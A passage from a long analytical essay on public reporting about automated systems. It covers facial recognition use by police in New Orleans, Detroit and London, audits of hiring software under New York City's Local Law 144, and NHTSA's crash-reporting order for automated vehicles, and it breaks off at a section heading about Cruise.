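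The council postponed the vote several times before one of the two sponsors, Oliver Thomas, withdrew the proposal. His campaign for mayor cited a new state law on immigration enforcement and the need for more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*. The law makes it a felony for local officials to refuse certain requests from federal immigration agencies. Opponents feared that the law would override the ordinance's ban on using face data for immigration enforcement. Nobody had counted false matches, and they do not seem to have decided the outcome.

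The pause was partial. Alerts still went to state and federal agencies, and Project NOLA's staff kept passing suspects' locations to city police by phone, text and email. Emails Wollenweber obtained show officers sending Lagarde photographs of suspects as late as November 2025. In one, Lagarde tells a detective that he has "reactivated your account". A month later he described his messages to city police as "unsolicited" tips, the only kind of help that fits the district attorney's argument.

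Press coverage therefore clearly changed what the public knew, but it had much less effect on what officers did. It brought the alerts before the council, which first responded by proposing to permit them. The app alerts had stopped before the story appeared, and other channels replaced at least some of them.

The 2022 ordinance was still in force when Stanley wrote in April 2026, and he thought it reasonable to presume that police were still using the system, though he had no proof. Wollenweber had received no records dated after November. Moreno is now mayor, and NPR's *New Orleans is pioneering live facial recognition surveillance* (2025) describes her and the police chief as at odds over the technology. On 31 August 2026 the city announced that it would not apply for a federal policing grant. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) says the grant came with conditions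 on immigration enforcement. The council still relies on the same kind of oversight, and in August it unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026).

The police department has also drafted a revised policy, which it had put out for public comment by December 2025. The New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* would make officers log all requests for and uses of facial recognition, including through "any outside entity". Investigators would have 30 days to record whether there was a match and an arrest. The policy would cover the detective in the phone case, but it is less clear that it would cover an unsolicited tip. The log would have no field for a match that proved wrong, although the department's first figures included that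 information without such a field.

One passage in the New Orleans draft requires evidence for an arrest to come from methods other than facial recognition. It gives examples in almost the same words as the directive that the Detroit Police Department (2023) revised in August 2023, including the same misplaced semicolon. Detroit adopted the wording after a public dispute over a wrongful arrest, so New Orleans may have borrowed a rule that Detroit adopted in response to its own mistake. Both departments may instead have copied a third document.

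### Detroit: weekly counts and three lawsuits

Detroit's weekly reports to the Board of Police Commissioners are public and more regular than those in New Orleans. The report for late July 2025 listed seven searches so far that year, all using pictures of Black men. Police were still filing reports in January 2026.

These counts show how much police use the technology. In BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit’s controversial use of facial recognition*, David Martin, a professor of urban studies, noted that the searches reported for one year amounted to only about 1 per cent of the city's violent crimes and called this "pretty judicious". That was a fair reading of the numbers he had, but they did not show whether any lead was wrong.

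In February 2023 Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of robbery and carjacking after a face search misidentified her. They held her for 11 hours. By then the city's 2019 safeguards had been in force for more than three years, and the board had been receiving weekly reports throughout. Woodruff sued, as Robert Williams and Michael Oliver had before her, and the three lawsuits revealed more about Detroit's errors than the weekly reports did.

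Detroit settled Williams's case in June 2024 for $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Under the settlement, police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone. They also may not put a person in a photo line-up because of a match unless independent evidence links that person to the crime, which rules out the sequence that led to Williams's arrest. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. During that time, the department cannot weaken these protections and must show the ACLU of Michigan any change before adopting it, according to an ACLU summary (2024).

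The settlement also required the department to look for similar cases, which nobody had done after Oliver's arrest. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) gave the department's Civil Rights Division 180 days to audit every case in which a face search had produced a lead and an arrest or warrant had followed. The audit was to use a log of requests that the department had kept since February 2017, and to cover arrests and warrants up to 10 August 2023. If the only evidence was a face match, or a face match and a line-up, the department had to inform the prosecutor, who could then tell the defence.

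The audit looks for arrests made on weak evidence, which is easier than establishing whether each match was right. It could miss a false match when police had some other evidence, and the findings go first to prosecutors, not to the people arrested. Still, the audit, which took a lawsuit to obtain, is the most thorough review produced by any of the police reporting regimes described so far.

In spring 2026 the department confirmed to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, that it had completed the audit, but could not immediately provide a summary. It also said it had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. This is hard to reconcile with the audit, which should have begun with a list of those arrests covering more than six years.

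### What reduced Detroit's searches

Detroit police now rarely use facial recognition. The figures below come from BridgeDetroit and from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Neither gives a total for 2022.

| Year | Face searches | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | Williams's arrest becomes public |
| 2021 | 136 | Williams sues the city |
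| 2023 | 100 | Police arrest Woodruff; the chief announces new rules in August |
| 2024 | 28 | Williams settlement in June; further policy changes in August |
| 2025 | 9 | Settlement in force all year |

The weekly reports cannot have been enough on their own to reduce searches, because police were filing them in 2020 and 2021, when searches went up. The first wave of publicity about Williams didn't reduce searches either. The department attributes the later fall to the August 2024 policy changes, and ACLU lawyer Ramis Wadood agrees that the stricter policies are having their intended effect.

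The timing suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If police had kept up their 2023 pace of about two searches a week, they would have made about 40 by 30 May 2024, when the police board approved the settlement's line-up rules, but they made 28 in all of 2024. Searches must therefore have fallen before the settlement took effect. One possible reason is the chief's August 2023 rules, which already required other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. Detectives may also have become wary after Woodruff's arrest, or the department may have been preparing for the settlement it was negotiating.

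Weekly counts in the board's archive could narrow this down by showing whether searches dropped in August 2023, during the negotiations or after the settlement. They would not separate the effect of Woodruff's lawsuit from that of the news coverage, because each reinforced the other. The figures do not prove it, but lawsuits probably mattered most in Detroit, directly through the settlement and indirectly through publicity.

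The remaining searches also produce leads less often. In 2020 about 60 per cent returned a possible match, for some 69 leads. In 2025 only one of nine searches did. If each search still had a 60 per cent chance of a match, nine searches would produce one match or none only about four times in a thousand, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Examiners may have become stricter, or detectives may now use facial recognition only when the picture is bad and everything else has failed.

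Whatever the cause, the drop limits the harm the searches can do. Nobody has published how many of Detroit's leads were wrong, but even if all of them were, reported searches would have contributed about 69 misidentified suspects in 2020 and one in 2025.

That ceiling depends on the reports being complete. Detroit now runs searches through the Michigan State Police, which keeps its own records. Detroit says it includes these searches in its reports to the board. BridgeDetroit tried to check by asking the state police how many requests Detroit had made since 2020. The state police said producing the records would cost $1,000. The outlet then narrowed its request and had no answer when it published.

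## London: published counts of false alerts from live facial recognition

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, publishes how often its live facial recognition software picks out the wrong person, a figure that American police reports leave out. This is the same technology that produced the New Orleans alerts, and the Met often runs it from cameras on top of a van. Officers look at each alert before deciding whether to stop the person.

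### What the Met publishes

The Metropolitan Police adds a row to an online table, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), for each deployment. The row for 3 August 2026 shows that officers spent three hours and 22 minutes on Cricklewood Broadway with a watchlist of 18,045. The system scanned about 3,500 faces and raised six alerts, five correct and one false. Police made two arrests. The row also gives the threshold, 0.64, and the reason for choosing the site, "crime hotspot".

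An annual report adds some detail about the people wrongly flagged. The latest, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), covers September 2024 to September 2025. It reports that deployments led to 962 arrests and produced ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The force published it on 31 October 2025, and its web page on facial recognition still listed it as the most recent on 19 November 2026.

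Publication seems to rest on the Met's own policy, which it can change, and not on any statute. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the Met's use of the cameras, describes a legal framework made up of common law powers, data protection law and the force's own rules. Under those rules, the Met may deploy the cameras only if it meets transparency requirements. It must normally announce deployments in advance and put its policy, impact assessments and "wider information" on its website.

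The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some reporting compulsory. Article 5 bans police from identifying people with live cameras in public places except for a few serious purposes. Where a country allows such use, its regulators must report on it every year to the European Commission, including the number and results of requests for authorisation, and the Commission publishes totals. Article 26 requires police to send regulators annual reports on searches of recorded images, which the Met's table does not cover. Neither article expressly requires a count of false matches.

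### One count, two error rates

The rows for January to August 2026 add up to 240 deployments, about 4 million faces, 2,372 alerts and 13 confirmed false alerts. Those 13 errors produce two very different rates:

13 ÷ 4,000,000 = about 0.0003 per cent of faces

13 ÷ 2,372 = about 0.55 per cent of alerts

The second rate is roughly 1,700 times the first. The Met divides false alerts by faces scanned, so its table gives Cricklewood Broadway a false alert rate of 0.028 per cent, although one in six alerts there was wrong.

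Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A person has about a one in 310,000 chance of setting off a false alert each time they walk past the cameras. An alert has about a one in 180 chance of being wrong. The second figure matters more when an officer is deciding how to treat the person flagged.

Measuring false alerts per face scanned can also make a useless system look excellent. The British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at London stations in 2026. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June and received one alert, which was false. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that the trial had by then scanned more than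 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with no arrests that came directly from the cameras.

| Deployments | Faces per false alert | False alerts as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Met, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 33,435 | 2.1% |
| Met, January to August 2026 | about 310,000 | 0.55% |
| British Transport Police, trial to June 2026 | about 330,000 | 100% |

The share of alerts that are false also has a weakness, because it falls when more wanted people walk past, even if the software is no better at telling faces apart. South West Londoner, a local news outlet, calculated from the Met's records that this share fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. Some of that fall could have come from better watchlists or a better choice of sites. Because the Met publishes the underlying counts, readers can at least calculate either rate themselves.

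The 13 false alerts are a minimum. Another 37 alerts in the 2026 table are "true" but "unconfirmed", which seems to mean that officers thought the match was right but never established who the person was. At least six more have no classification, including three at King's Cross on 16 May that apparently led to three arrests. If all of these alerts were wrong, the total would be 56, or 2.4 per cent of alerts, which is still low but about four times the confirmed rate.

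### What ten false alerts can show about race

Eight of the ten people who set off false alerts in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether luck could plausibly explain the result depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was 20 per cent and everyone ran the same risk of a false alert, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black is about 1 in 13,000, so luck would be a very poor explanation. At 40 per cent the chance is about 1 in 80. At 50 per cent it is about 1 in 18, which narrowly fails the usual test of statistical significance.

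The Met's system cannot provide the true share, because it blurs the faces of people who do not match and deletes their biometric data almost immediately. The Court of Appeal has called that deletion a "crucial" safeguard, so keeping the data to check for bias would do more harm than good. An observer could instead estimate the share by counting a sample of passers-by at each site.

Even a clear imbalance would not prove that the software is worse at recognising Black faces. If many people on a watchlist are Black, a Black passer-by has more chances to resemble one of them, so false alerts could fall more heavily on Black people even if the software were equally accurate for every pair of faces. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6. It found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, according to a Met witness whose account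 nobody challenged in court. Ten cases are too few to separate the effect of the watchlist from that of the software.

The ten cases show who was affected by the errors that year, whatever the cause. More cases would help explain why, but the 2026 table does not list ethnicity, so the 13 new false alerts cannot yet be added to the analysis.

### What the counts leave out

On 23 February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers on street patrols to keep young people away from gangs, after live facial recognition mistook him for his brother. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

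Holgate and Farbey write that the officers doubted they had the right man, but questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The stop lasted 30 minutes, according to South West Londoner. The Met's current format would record all this as one false alert. The table shows whether an alert led to an arrest, some other outcome or no action, but not how long officers held anyone or what they demanded. The annual report gives slightly more detail, disclosing that officers did not stop four of the ten people.

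Thompson's case also shows why an average risk can mislead. A man who looks like his brother faces a higher risk than the average of one in 310,000, because he could set off the same alert at every deployment for as long as his brother stays on the watchlist.

Missed matches are also absent from the counts, because nobody knows when a wanted person walks past without triggering an alert. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, part of the national guidance for police, forces can measure misses only by putting known people, such as officers, on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras. Ordinary deployments reveal very little about misses. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in Thompson's case, found that on average the cameras correctly identified 0.06 per cent of the watchlist, or about nine people per deployment.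 The other 15,500 may have been nowhere near the cameras, or some may have walked past undetected.

The largest gap in the published figures is searches of stored images, the kind that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. The Met compares pictures from CCTV, phones and the public with some of its custody photographs, and a person reviews any match. The Metropolitan Police page links to policies and impact assessments for these searches but not to any count of searches or errors, so a mistake like the one in Detroit could happen in London without appearing in the published figures.

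In October 2023 the policing minister encouraged more such searches, asking chief constables to double their use of facial recognition on the Police National Database, which forces across the country share. Some months later the National Physical Laboratory was still testing an updated version of the database's algorithm for the Home Office. A laboratory test can show that an algorithm makes more mistakes with some groups than others, but not how many people police have wrongly investigated.

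Someone unhappy about a face search may complain to the police, sue, or go to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The Met's table has no column for any of these, which are recorded in one or more other places. The ICO has received a formal request for the number of complaints about facial recognition and of reprimands it has issued, which suggests that it does not routinely publish these figures.

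### What changed after the errors became public

The Met made its system stricter in the months after it stopped Thompson. On 14 March 2024, three weeks after the stop, it decided to review its policy. Thompson began a legal challenge on 24 May with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had seen the stop. The Met raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 on 11 July and to 0.64 on 25 July, and a new policy followed on 11 September.

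None of the 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of 2024 was false. Earlier in the year, 2.1 per cent of alerts had been false. At that rate, the chance of no false alerts among 453 would have been about 1 in 15,000. The higher threshold is the obvious explanation, although the new policy also changed the rules on watchlists and locations.

The Met's reason for raising the threshold is much less clear. The judgment doesn't state it, and attributes the policy review to "operational experience". The Met had been publishing deployment figures before then, but the timing is at least as consistent with the Thompson case having prompted the change. The published counts are more useful for checking whether the change worked, which almost nobody outside the police could do in Detroit or New Orleans.

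Correct alerts also became rarer, falling from about one for every 720 faces in the first part of 2024 to about one for every 1,700 in 2026. The system may be missing more matches, as usually happens when the threshold is raised. But the Met may also have moved to places with fewer wanted people, or arrested many of those it used to find. A test with known people on the watchlist would help show whether the system is missing more matches.

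Thompson settled his own claim in December 2024, and the settlement included a payment to him. He and Carlo then challenged the new policy, arguing that it left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. They lost in April 2026. The judges did not decide whether the cameras were accurate enough or whether their use was proportionate, because the claimants had not raised those issues. In a commentary on the case, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

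The Met has used its low error count to argue for using the cameras more. When it published its 2025 report, it said it would be "scaling up". After the court ruling, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the technology "highly accurate" in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, citing 12 false alerts among more than three million faces the previous year. Two months later, the force planned to extend the cameras to crime hotspots across the West End.

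Campaigners draw a different conclusion from the same numbers. Big Brother Watch (2025) found it "alarming" that police had scanned over three million people in a year, an objection that would apply even if the software made no mistakes. In Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026), critics of the West End plan said police were "rushing ahead" without regulation. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, drew on years of tracking the deployments to write an alternative to the Met's annual report.

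Scanning more faces produces more false alerts even if the error rate stays the same. The Met scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments in the eight months to 10 May 2025, and more than twice as many faces in the first eight months of 2026. The false alert rate per face was about the same in 2026 as in the year to September 2025, but the Met recorded 13 false alerts in the eight months of 2026, compared with ten in the whole of the earlier year.

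Another force, Essex Police, paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force did so before the regulator audited it, and there is no sign that published error counts prompted the decision.

Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations in its audits of five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that the auditors found better compliance in live facial recognition than in searches of stored images, where the public has far less information about errors.

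## New York City: published bias audits and complaints about hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish how applicants of each race and sex fare when hiring software assesses them. By contrast, the Metropolitan Police had no record of who had walked past its cameras, so it could not tell whether the cameras were more likely to misidentify Black people. The New York law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. It also gives job applicants a way to complain. Few employers have published an audit, and hardly anyone has complained.

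### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or rank people for hiring or promotion, but only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets the city's test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 45 per cent and a reference 15 per cent, but it would if the first two weights were swapped.

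An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. Under the rule text in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. This notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

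Candidates can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which can seek fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. The total could be far higher because the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. These duties fall only on employers, not on software vendors. Washington State, by contrast, makes vendors of facial recognition disclose bias complaints to agencies that want to buy the technology.

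A bias audit differs from an incident report in that it summarises many decisions in a table and does not identify anyone whom the software wrongly turned down. Local Law 144 also does not require an employer to act on a bad result, and a New York City data profile (2025) lists this gap among the law's limitations. The employer may post the figures and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

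### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. It is the share of a group that the software selects, divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 84 of the women:

Men: 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50

Women: 84 ÷ 200 = 0.42

Women's impact ratio: 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84

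US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio of 0.84 is above that threshold.

Suppose another 60 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor must report their number but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 60 were women the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 84 ÷ 260, or 0.32, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.65. If all 60 were women it advanced, the ratio would be 1.11. The published 0.84 could therefore be consistent with either a serious disadvantage for women or a slight advantage.

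Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this method to the 116 audits they had found by November 2024. Of these, 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave the number missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely because it puts every unknown applicant in the same group. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

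For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the women's ratio is a perfect 1, but an employer may interview only the 20 people with the highest scores, and all 20 could be men.

### A search of 391 employers

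Wright and colleagues tested the law a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as if they were looking for work. They checked 391 employers, drawn at random from a list of mostly firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and found both for only 11 employers.

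These counts come from a sample that leaned towards professional jobs, and 124 of the employers had no New York vacancy at the time. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Even among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

An employer without an audit on its website may not have broken the law. It might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. It might never have heard of the law, or it might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a problem that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't.

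Virginia had the same problem with police departments that filed no facial recognition reports, and a similar remedy would help here. Every employer above a certain size could declare each year whether it uses hiring software and, if it considers the software exempt, why. Employers seem able to answer this. When the researchers emailed the firms in their sample, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. A false declaration would also give the city something specific to investigate. The researchers themselves propose changing the definition to cover any software that reduces a candidate to a score or rank, so that coverage would no longer depend on how an employer describes its decision-making.

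A year later, audits were still rare. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent used applicant tracking software, which often includes some automated screening. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers found 25 audit reports from 2023, but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them.

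### Whether employers hide poor results

An employer with a poor ratio has good reason not to publish it. The audit, which the employer pays for, could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Local Law 144 has no safe harbour, a rule that would limit how others can use a report against whoever filed it. A company's lawyers might reasonably decide that a city fine is the smaller risk, especially since Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote.

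Some employers seem to have made that choice. In interviews for a companion study to the Cornell search, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken its audit down before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the software in New York.

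In the later and larger collection, however, 53 per cent of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the first collection than it appears to, because each audit covers the sexes, several racial categories and the combinations of the two, and so can easily have 20 ratios. If each ratio had the same 2.3 per cent chance of being low as in the first collection, about 38 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Many employers have evidently published figures that could expose them to legal risk. The auditors' accounts are still good evidence that other employers withheld theirs, though nobody knows how many.

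An employer with a low ratio could often fairly reply that the number misleads without context. The ratio doesn't account for differences in applicants' qualifications, and a few decisions can change it a lot. If the most successful group advances at 50 per cent and another group has 20 applicants, the second group's ratio is 0.8 if eight advance and 0.7 if seven do. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so the published ratio may mostly describe other companies' applicants. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by HireVue, a hiring software vendor. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list impact ratios and data reliability among the difficulties their auditing firm,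 Eticas, met when it built software to automate the audits.

But the same faults can make a biased tool look fair. When there is too little real data, an auditor may use "test data", and one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. The complaint about missing context is therefore a better reason to publish more than to publish nothing. An audit could give the cut-off score the employer uses and the share of the data that came from the employer's own applicants.

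Applicants would also need to know how they would fare without the software. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so a candidate who sees a ratio of 0.75 and asks for a human reviewer may fare worse.

### Two complaints in two years

Complaints were supposed to reveal what employers did not publish. In September 2024 DCWP told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that period, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Cunningham and Witt give no number in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) but describe the complaints as "very few".

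The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, to complain about hiring software. Nine of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Helpline staff did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring software, so the city's records would not have revealed the problem.

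However, misdirected calls cannot explain most of the shortage of complaints. If three in four real complaints were also misdirected, the two that arrived would imply only about eight attempts in two years. More likely, candidates didn't know they had anything to complain about. Someone who receives a rejection, or no reply at all, doesn't know whether software ranked them, let alone whether the employer gave its score enough weight for the law to apply. Rejected applicants seldom see evidence like the picture officers showed Robert Williams in Detroit, which was the only reason he learned about the face search.

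DCWP also looked for violations itself, reviewing 32 companies and finding one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the bias auditors' independence, the data and the public posting, though the department might have had an answer to some of them. The choice of companies was at least as serious a weakness as the quality of the review. The 32 came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so the review could not have found an employer that had published nothing.

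The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate without a complaint but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power. The department also made little use of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help it assess the tools.

### What the city has changed since

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training, proper tracking, closer checks of bias audits and more use of the technology office. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, DCWP declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller's auditors had found.

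The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because the department relies on complaints from people who cannot see the violation and would lack evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The changes it accepted will help candidates who already suspect a violation, but they won't lead many more candidates to suspect one.

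Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at the start of 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to businesses, describes the department's new research and analytics division and its early focus on algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. This suggests the threat of enforcement is starting to influence legal advice, though no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public.

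The city's rule appears unchanged. In July 2026, DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still showed the version that took effect three years earlier, including its definition of a covered tool. A Connecticut law that applies from October 2027 will require employers to notify candidates about hiring software but will not require them to audit it. If they do test for bias, a court may consider the testing when it hears a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to look for problems.

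New York's law appears to have led some employers to use less hiring software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service reported that others were cutting back. Whether this has reduced discrimination depends on how fairly the people who took over the screening do it, and nobody audits their decisions.

New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. If the researchers ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores, the city could get its first estimate of how many employers should have published an audit.

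## Automated vehicles: compulsory crash reports to the US road safety regulator

New York's hiring law leaves each employer to work out whether it has anything to publish. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, names the companies that must report crashes in its Standing General Order, and requires them to report serious ones within days of learning about them. Companies have filed thousands of reports since 2021, some of which have led to recalls. But a company can report only what it knows, and it may not report all of that. In 2023, Cruise left out the worst part of a crash, although it knew what had happened.

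### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA originally sent its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list now has 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of chips and software. The order covers both driver assistance and self-driving systems. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, controls steering and speed while a human driver watches the road. A self-driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

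The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Handing control back to the driver just before a collision therefore doesn't exempt the company from reporting. The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not checked the facts. The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, relaxed several rules.

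| Crash with the system in use | 2023 version | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | One day, with an update within ten | Five days |
| Air bag deployed | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days for self-driving; not reportable on that ground for driver assistance |
| Other property damage, self-driving only | Monthly, all crashes | Monthly, if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the car struck something |
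| No crashes that month | Monthly report saying so | Nothing |

Makers of add-on equipment have to report too. One company on the list is comma.ai, whose openpilot software controls the steering and speed of cars that other companies built. A carmaker may be unable to tell that someone else's software was steering its car. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes an investigation that the regulator opened in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles.

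### Why NHTSA relaxed the order

Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order in 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA amended it instead and explained why in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most notable crashes. The new $1,000 threshold was meant to filter out crashes in which another vehicle bumped a stationary robotaxi.

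These are reasonable grounds for a longer deadline, since a fast report has little value if nobody acts on it for days. The case for dropping tow-away crashes is weaker. Makers no longer have to report a crash that wrecks a car using a driver assistance system if no air bag deploys, nobody goes to hospital and no pedestrian or cyclist is involved. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and said the department should have strengthened the programme.

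The amendment also ended the monthly report that companies had to file even when they had no crashes. The lack of such "zero reports" in Virginia made it hard to tell which police departments were ignoring the law. NHTSA can still ask a company why it has filed nothing, but filing nothing is no longer a breach in itself.

### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports in data files that it updates monthly. The files give the company, the model, the month of the crash, the type of road and what the car hit. They leave out the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information:

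- the version of the automated system
- whether the car was operating in conditions that the system was designed for
- the narrative description of the crash

Outside researchers would probably want these fields most. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, information covered by a properly filed confidentiality request stays confidential until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request. Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

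NHTSA can still investigate because it can read the full reports, but the redactions make it hard for anyone else to connect a report with a known crash. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal US crashes that an investigation had identified in the redacted records. Tesla had reported that Autopilot or its more advanced driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), was engaged in each crash, but this does not prove that the system caused them.

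### What Cruise left out

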